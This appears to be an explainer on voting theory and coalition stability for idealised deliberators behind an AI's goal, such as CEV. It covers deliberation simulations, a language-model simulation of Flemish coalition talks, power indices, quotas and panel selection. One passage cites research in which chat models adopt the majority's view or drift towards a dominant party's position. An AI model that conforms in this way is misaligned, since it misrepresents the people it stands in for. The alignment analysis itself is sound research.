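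The main evidence comes from deliberative polls, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single dimension. According to Sahrani, this share rose after discussion. It rose more when people learned more and when the issue had an obvious dimension, and less when the issue was already prominent in public debate.

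The implications for idealised deliberators are unclear. They would learn far more than poll participants, which should bring their rankings closer to one dimension. But they would also have discussed every issue at length, and well-discussed issues showed the smallest gains. Rankings of verdicts that cover dozens of questions are also much less likely to fit one dimension than rankings on a single policy issue.

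### Discussion that creates cycles

Simulations suggest that discussion can also create cycles. Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy built a model in which voters announce their rankings in turn and listeners move their own rankings towards each one. Sahrani repeated their work with 51 voters, three options and 5,400 simulations. When voters gave their own ranking a weight below about 0.73 out of 1, no cycles remained. With weights between about 0.73 and 0.85, under one of the three measures of distance between rankings, groups that began without a cycle could end up with one. In that range, exactly three different rankings remained after discussion, dividing the voters into three blocs.

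Sahrani also built a model in which people average one another's policy views and beliefs about where candidates stand, giving more weight to those they trust. In simulated elections, this reduced cycles and brought rankings closer to fitting on one dimension. But repeated averaging tends to make people's opinions alike, so the result is partly built into the model.

The model did less well with real people. Sahrani compared it with America in One Room, an experiment in which American voters discussed national policy, using the 247 of 523 participants with complete answers. For individuals, assuming that nobody changed their mind gave better predictions than the model. The model did better for groups with similar starting views, but only in the first few rounds, after which its simulated people converged too much. In the best-fitting version, people whom others trusted more gave more weight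 to their own opinions. Basing trust on political knowledge worked less well, though the knowledge test covered facts about government rather than the policies under discussion. If idealised deliberators behaved the same way, a widely trusted person would be harder to persuade and could draw others into a large bloc without having the best arguments.

People can also manipulate a discussion before anyone votes. Suppose that, in Rad and Roy's model, Ana ranks the options A, B, C and refuses to change her mind. Everyone else ranks them B, A, C and gives equal weight to their own ranking and the one they hear. If Ana is honest, the others may keep their ranking, since no ranking lies between hers and theirs. If she exaggerates by announcing A, C, B, the halfway point is A, B, C, so they move to her real ranking.

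Sahrani proves this problem is general. A fixed procedure for discussion, followed by a vote, is a voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the whole process when there are three or more possible winners. Reading people's minds after the discussion would not help, because by then the others sincerely hold the ranking Ana wanted them to have.

### Simulated coalition talks in Flanders

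Language models can simulate negotiations in ordinary language. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) recreates the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The simulation included only the three parties that went on to govern together, the N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, so the coalition was fixed in advance.

Developers usually train chat models to be agreeable and neutral, which makes them poor partisans. Van Mulders and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 for each party in two stages. Each model first learned to speak as its party, saying "we will" instead of "the party proposes", from answers based on the party's manifesto. It then learned from pairs of answers to prefer the partisan answer over a neutral or opposing one. During the talks, each model also received up to five relevant manifesto passages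 per turn, to keep it from conceding core promises.

The talks covered 22 policy areas and lasted four rounds. A further instance of the N-VA's trained model played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks, and drafted the agreement. It had instructions to act as a neutral broker and figures for each party's voting power. In early tests, a formateur without party training had favoured the moderate parties even when it had those figures.

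Van Mulders and colleagues ran the simulation three times. They used another language model to trace each provision to its source, then gave a party three points for each promise that survived intact, two for each that was weakened, and one for each contribution to a combined provision. The parties ranked in the same order in all three runs.

| Party | Share of influence in the simulation | Share of the coalition's seats |
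|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| CD&V | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 28.2% | 22.9% |

The N-VA's lead might reflect its size or the fact that its model wrote the drafts. A test with a formateur from another party would help separate these two explanations. The score also gives a provision on animal welfare as much weight as one on education.

About 10 per cent of the simulated provisions appeared in the real coalition agreement, 36 per cent appeared in part and 54 per cent were absent. The match was best in education, where 75 per cent appeared at least in part, and much worse in finance, where 28 per cent did. About 29 per cent of all the simulated provisions had no source in any manifesto, and many of these included invented budgets or deadlines. The real agreement lacked 72 per cent of the unsourced provisions, compared with 47 per cent of the promises that survived intact.

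Three things weaken this match as evidence of realistic bargaining. The real parties started from their manifestos, so a program that copied manifesto promises without negotiating would also match part of the agreement. The agreement had been public for years before Google released Gemma 3, so it may have been in the model's training data. No human experts checked the automated comparison.

The simulation is closer to bargaining between delegates than to reflection, because the training and the manifesto passages were meant to keep the models to their parties' positions. It can show how a drafter's role or a party's size might affect a deal between delegates with fixed aims, but not whether people who learned more would still want what their party promised.

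A designer who used ordinary chat models to stand in for idealised people would face the opposite problem. Van Mulders and colleagues cite research in which such models adopt the majority's view or drift towards the dominant party's position. If a thousand of them agreed, it might be because of their training, not because the people they represented would have agreed. Training the models to be partisan might remove that false agreement, but the designer would then be deciding in advance how firmly each person would hold their views.

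## Which starting compositions favour stable winning coalitions

Who is in the starting group can determine who wins before deliberation begins. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* suggests asking, for any proposed AI goal, what type of person would gain disproportionate influence over it. The answer depends partly on the rules. For example, a random-dictator fallback can reward a hostile minority. It also depends on how large the blocs are, how many dimensions they disagree on, how many deliberators there are and who picks them.

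### Bloc sizes and voting power

A bloc with more votes does not always have more power. The Banzhaf index measures a bloc's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if the bloc left. The bloc's index is this count divided by the total of all blocs' counts. LibreTexts' *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* credits Lionel Penrose with creating the index in 1946 and John Banzhaf with reintroducing it in 1965.

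Suppose 100 deliberators form blocs of 40, 35 and 25, and winning takes 51 votes. A bloc gets a mark for each winning coalition that would lose without it. Any two blocs can win together but none can win alone, so both members of each pair get a mark. The coalition of all three earns no marks, because any two could win without the third. Each bloc has two of the six marks, and so a third of the power. The same is true of blocs of 49, 49 and 2.

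| Blocs | Power with a quota of 51 | Power with a quota of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 49, 49, 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 50, 49, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 51, 48, 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |

Under a quota of 51, a bloc that grows from 49 members to 51 goes from a third of the power to all of it. Similar but smaller jumps occur in real parliaments. *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* gives an example from Scotland in which the Liberal Democrats had 14 more seats than the Greens, but each party had 11.1 per cent of the power. The Conservatives had just one more seat than the Liberal Democrats, but 18.5 per cent of the power.

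With a quota of 67, the two larger blocs need each other's votes but not the smallest bloc's, so the smallest bloc gets nothing. Supermajority rules protect minorities large enough to block, but they can also make a small bloc's votes worthless.

The larger blocs might therefore want a higher quota. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a constitution self-stable if a vote held under its own rules would not change it. If blocs care only about their Banzhaf power, a quota of 51 is not self-stable in the first two cases, because the two largest blocs have enough votes (75 or 98) to raise the quota to 67, which would increase each one's power from a third to a half. The smallest bloc could never reverse the change. The larger blocs might still hesitate, since each would also be giving the other a veto.

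### Which partnerships last

Power indices can also help predict which alliances would hold. Karos (2013), in *Coalition Formation in General Apex Games Under Monotonic Power Indices*, assumes that people prefer coalitions in which they have more power, as a party might prefer a government that gave it more cabinet seats. A coalition is stable if no group could form a different one that gave all its members more power.

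The calculations below use the Shapley–Shubik index. As *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains, this index depends on which voter is pivotal in each order in which voters could join a coalition. A voter is pivotal if their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices often differ a little. For blocs of 50, 49 and 1 with a quota of 51, the Shapley–Shubik figures are 67, 17 and 17 per cent, while the Banzhaf figures are 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

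With blocs of 40, 35 and 25 and a quota of 51, any coalition of two blocs is stable. Each partner has half the power, and no other coalition would give either more. But if the bloc of 40 splits into two blocs of 20, no coalition is stable. The bloc of 35 can now win with any one of the others, and the three smaller blocs can win together.

| Winning coalition | Power of the 35 | Power of each smaller member | Who would leave, and for what |
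|---|---|---|---|
| The 35 and one smaller bloc | 1/2 | 1/2 | The 35 would join the other two smaller blocs and have 2/3 |
| The 35 and two smaller blocs | 2/3 | 1/6 | The two would join the third smaller bloc and have 1/3 each |
| The three smaller blocs | 0 | 1/3 | Any one of them would join the 35 and have 1/2 |
| All four | 1/2 | 1/6 | The three smaller blocs would leave together and have 1/3 each |

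According to Karos, Prakash Shenoy showed in 1979 that this is the only such game with up to four players in which no coalition is stable under the Shapley–Shubik index. Raising the quota to 61 makes three-bloc coalitions stable, because any three blocs can then win and no two can. Each partner has a third of the power and no reason to leave.

Karos proves a more general result about one large player, or a group of them, facing many equal small players. A stable coalition always exists if the large player needs more than half of the small ones to win. However many small players the large one needs, every stable coalition contains at least half of them. If this held for idealised deliberators, a large faction could not keep power for long by allying with a few small ones.

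These results depend on power determining each partner's share. If blocs can negotiate their shares, an excluded bloc can tempt a partner away with a better offer, as in the division of computing power.

### Partners who prefer each other

Alliances can also last because people like their partners. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) studies hedonic games, in which each person cares only about who else is in their coalition. A stable arrangement exists if the game has the top-coalition property: within any set of people, there is some group that each member likes at least as much as any other group they could belong to within that set.

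Suppose four people at positions 0, 3, 4 and 9 on a line must form pairs, and each prefers the closest partner. The people at 3 and 4 choose each other. Those at 0 and 9 are left with each other, and neither can persuade the people at 3 or 4 to switch partners.

The property fails if Ana most wants to work with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Cleo with Ana. If Ana and Ben pair up, Ben will leave for Cleo, who prefers him to being alone. Cleo will then leave Ben for Ana, and Ana will leave Cleo for Ben. Admiration can produce this cycle because, unlike closeness of values, it need not be mutual. Idealised deliberators would therefore probably form more stable alliances if they chose partners with similar values than if they chose the people they most admired. Even a stable pair may be too small to win a vote.

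The four blocs also lack this property. The bloc of 35 would most like to have two partners, but each of those partners would rather be its only partner. If the bloc of 35 loses one of them, its power falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This is an example of the paradox described in *A note on the paradox of smaller coalitions* (Dimitrov and Haake, 2006), which credits Shenoy with the result that a stable coalition exists if the paradox never occurs.

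### Disagreement along one dimension

Neither index accounts for what the blocs want. If opinions lie along a line, a bloc's position can matter far more than its size. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, restate Duncan Black's 1948 result that if preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative under majority rule.

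If 101 deliberators are arranged from left to right, the 51st is the median, with 50 people on each side. If someone proposes an option to the right of the median's favourite, the median and all 50 people to the left vote against it. An option to the left loses in the same way, so the median's favourite is in the core.

Suppose blocs of 49, 2 and 49 are arranged in that order. The two people in the middle get their favourite outcome, even though the Banzhaf index gives each bloc a third of the power. The two large blocs could outvote them together, but no alternative is better for both. If one of the large blocs were in the middle instead, it would get its favourite.

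Almost all real elections have a Condorcet winner, and in partisan elections voters' preferences largely line up from left to right. This is weak evidence about idealised deliberators, because an election chooses among a few candidates, while their verdict could cover dozens of unrelated questions.

### Disagreement along several dimensions

With two or more dimensions, an unbeaten outcome usually requires an unlikely arrangement of voters' favourites, which Charles Plott identified in 1967. Suppose the number of voters is odd, no two share a favourite outcome, and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their favourite. An outcome is then unbeaten under majority rule only if it is one voter's favourite and the other voters' favourites form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it.

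For example, suppose Ana's favourite is at (0, 0), Ben's at (−3, 0), Cleo's at (2, 0), Dan's at (0, 4) and Eve's at (0, −1). Ana's favourite is unbeaten, because any move away from it can please at most one of Ben and Cleo and at most one of Dan and Eve. But if Dan's favourite shifts slightly to (1, 4), then Cleo, Dan and Eve all prefer (0.1, −0.02) to Ana's favourite. Every other point can be beaten too.

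Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own favourite, and every outcome loses a majority vote to some other outcome, then a chain of majority votes can lead from any outcome to any other. Suppose Ana's favourite is (0, 0), Ben's is (10, 0) and Cleo's is (0, 10). The table shows how far each outcome is from each person's favourite.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who votes for the change |
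|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Starting point |
| (6.5, 6.5) | 9.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | Ben and Cleo |
| (6.5, −6) | 8.8 | 6.9 | 17.3 | Ana and Ben |
| (−6, −6) | 8.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 | Ana and Cleo |
| (15, 15) | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Ben and Cleo |

Each change wins by two votes to one, but after four votes all three people are much worse off than at the start. Somebody who controlled the voting order could lead short-sighted voters to almost any outcome. But deliberators who foresaw the last vote would refuse to begin. McKelvey's theorem shows only that such a sequence of votes exists. Under simple elimination voting, outcomes near the centre of opinion usually win.

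Yes-or-no questions can cause a similar problem if their answers are logically connected. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI should permit mind-copying if and only if it is safe and fair. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but unfair, and Cleo thinks it is fair but unsafe. Two of the three think it is safe and two think it is fair, but a majority, Ben and Cleo, would forbid it.

*The Condorcet set* examines what happens if a group decides such questions one at a time, by majority vote unless earlier answers force the result. If Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on safety and fairness first, they have to permit copying. If they vote on permission and safety first, they forbid copying and have to declare it unfair. For some sets of questions the order can matter greatly, which is a version of McKelvey's result, but for others the possible outcomes are well behaved.

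### Quotas that stop the cycles

A high enough quota guarantees a stable outcome even when people disagree along several dimensions. In *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, Greenberg (1979) considered options that form a bounded, continuous space with d dimensions, and voters whose preferences are continuous and favour compromises between options they like. Under these conditions, an unbeaten outcome is guaranteed to exist if and only if the quota is more than d/(d + 1) of the voters.

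A quota of exactly two-thirds fails in two dimensions when three equal blocs sit at the corners of a triangle. From any point inside the triangle, a step straight towards one side brings the outcome closer to the two blocs at the ends of that side, which together have two-thirds of the votes. With a quota above two-thirds, any three winning coalitions must have a member in common, which is the kind of overlap that the Nakamura number measures.

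The quota needed to guarantee an unbeatable option approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that if people's attitudes are sufficiently similar, a quota of 64 per cent makes the average voter's favourite unbeatable, however many dimensions there are. Roughly, people must judge options by distance from their own favourite or in a similarly regular way, and opinion must form one mass that thins out from the middle, with no gaps or separate peaks. A bell curve meets the version of this second condition in their 1991 paper.

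| Dimensions | Quota must exceed, for any spread of opinion | Quota must exceed, for a single mass of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63.2% |

The figures in the last column come from the formula 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d, which never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent. In two dimensions, if people are spread evenly over a triangle instead of gathered at its corners, the average opinion is at the triangle's centre of gravity. A line through that centre parallel to one side cuts off a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the people, which leaves 5/9, or 55.6 per cent, on the other side. No other line through the centre has more than 5/9 of the people on one side, so no proposal can win more than 55.6 per cent against the average opinion.

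Extrapolation could make this condition easier or harder to meet. Yudkowsky expected more knowledge to remove disagreements caused by different guesses about facts, which might bring people closer together. But if long reflection sorted people into a few consistent philosophies, opinion would cluster at the corners of the triangle and the 64 per cent guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee is therefore least likely to apply when there are distinct blocs that could form coalitions.

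Higher quotas also change who has influence. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek 2012) models a committee that votes repeatedly between two options until one reaches the quota, where every delay leaves members worse off. The median voter determines the outcome under simple majority rule, but a supermajority rule shifts that power to more extreme voters. If idealised deliberators voted this way, a quota chosen to prevent cycles could give more power to the people most willing to hold out.

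### How many deliberators

Modelling everyone might be too expensive, so a designer might extrapolate a random panel instead. A small panel could easily give a minority bloc a majority. A bloc that makes up 40 per cent of the population would have a majority on a random panel of 11 about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent of the time on a panel of 101.

| Bloc's share of the population | Majority on a panel of 11 | Majority on a panel of 101 | Majority on a panel of 1,001 |
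|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 0.001% | Almost never |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | Less than one in a billion |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |

Small panels also weaken a narrow majority. A bloc with 51 per cent of the population would lack a majority on a panel of 11 almost half the time. This gives the other 49 per cent some protection before the draw, but none afterwards if it goes against them.

Sampling can also remove the bloc that holds the balance of power. In a population split 49, 49 and 2 per cent, neither large bloc has a majority. A random panel of 11 contains nobody from the small bloc about 80 per cent of the time, and one of the large blocs then has a majority of the places. Even a panel of 101 leaves out the small bloc about 13 per cent of the time. A designer could reserve places for each bloc, but would have to know what the blocs were before the extrapolation revealed them.

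Even a large group can have a stable winning coalition if many of its members are copies of one person, because copies who think alike vote as a bloc. Suppose 11 people, including Ana, each have one vote, and the procedure then adds ten copies of Ana with one vote each. Ana and her copies now have 11 of the 21 votes, a majority, and no outsider can win them over one at a time as long as they keep thinking alike.

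If people could copy themselves before the extrapolation began, a rule of one vote per mind would reward them for doing so. Giving each original person one vote, to divide among any copies, would remove that reward. But copies who had lived apart for centuries might have little in common, and could reasonably object to sharing a vote.

### Who chooses the deliberators

A designer who can redraw the panel has much more power than one who must accept the first draw. For example, a designer from the 40 per cent bloc could keep drawing panels until that bloc has a majority.

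| Draws allowed | Chance of a majority on a panel of 11 | Chance of a majority on a panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 57% | 6% |
| 16 | 99% | 29% |

Yudkowsky worried about the same kind of search when he discussed what programmers should do if CEV produced something terrible. They could start again from a different base, such as an idealised generic human, with or without an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. But he would call it gerrymandering if they searched through several acceptable designs for one that suited them especially well.

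He equated his limit of about three attempts to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A choice between two options is one bit, so a choice among three is log₂ 3, or about 1.6. He thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to look through 16 designs, which would be four bits. Arbital adds the practical objection that if it took a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden, rather than one with no flaws.

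A designer may need only one well-chosen base to influence the outcome, so counting attempts does not fully measure that influence. Yudkowsky objected to a proposal to rely on the wisest and kindest people. He argued that programmers who used their own definitions of wisdom and kindness to search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. If the wisest people might not be wise enough, he would extrapolate them further, and then he saw no reason not to extrapolate everyone.

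He did allow the programmers to try more than one way of extrapolating people if the first produced no agreement. The search should be small, look only for agreement without creating it where there is none, and stop at the first adequate result. A Last Judge should check the answer. In his example, the procedure varies how far it extrapolates people and tries two orders for the steps. Even this limited search could favour a coalition. If people agreed at one stage of reflection and disagreed at the next, the procedure would stop at the stage where they agreed.

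Arbital's entry on CEV defends a base of all living humans as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. This base would include young children and members of uncontacted tribes, who cannot ask for a vote, but leave out other mammals and the dead. If most living people's extrapolated volitions favoured including the dead, the AI could add them later. Far more people have died than are alive now, so including the dead from the start would make the living a minority.

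One commenter on the entry doubts that the living are the obvious choice. A rich person could propose weighting people by their current influence, a traditionalist could include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children could include future generations. The commenter also points out that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI, and so seem unlikely to discourage them from fighting over it. Powerful people might still accept equal votes if they feared that a rival would otherwise take everything.

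Arbital also proposes a check by the project's contributors. After extrapolating everyone, the AI would ask the contributors' extrapolated volitions, weighted by contribution, to approve or reject the result. The contributors would form a coalition that could block a result but not propose one. To limit strategic behaviour, the AI would remove any worry about the check from the people it extrapolated, and would stop the contributors from rejecting a tolerable result in the hope of a better one.

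If the contributors rejected the result, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, but leave out the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given unchecked power. In Arbital's example, 90 per cent of people are selfish. If the AI removed them all, the other 10 per cent would decide everything, so the test of selfishness would matter more than any later vote. If the contributors rejected this second result too, the AI would shut down safely.

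### Starting compositions compared

In the table below, "theorem" means that the stability result follows from the stated assumption. Each row's claim about whether idealised deliberators would satisfy that assumption is an inference.

| Starting composition | Likely winning coalition | Stability | Assumption doing the work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bloc as large as the quota | That bloc alone | Stable | Its members share the same favourite verdict | Theorem |
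| Blocs of 40, 35 and 25, quota of 51 | Any two blocs | Stable | Power fixes each partner's share | Theorem |
| Blocs of 35, 25, 20 and 20, quota of 51 | The 35 with one or two others, or the three smaller blocs | No coalition is stable | Power fixes each partner's share | Theorem |
| Groups whose members all like their own group best | Any such group that meets the quota | Stable | People care only about who their partners are | Theorem |
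| Opinions along one line, majority rule | A majority that includes the median | The median's favourite is stable | Preferences are single-peaked | Theorem |
| Opinions in several dimensions without exact symmetry, an odd number of voters, majority rule | Changing majorities | No outcome is stable | People prefer closer outcomes and no two share a favourite | Theorem |
| Opinions in several dimensions, quota of 64% | A broad group around the average opinion | The average voter's favourite is stable | Opinion forms a single mass | Theorem |
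| A small random panel | Whichever bloc the draw favours | Probably stable once the panel is chosen | Blocs stay united and nobody redraws the panel | Inference |
| Many copies of one person, each with a vote | The copies | Probably stable until they diverge | Copies continue to think alike | Inference |
| A base chosen after many attempts | The bloc the designers favour | Probably as stable as any solid majority | Designers can see the results and try again | Inference |
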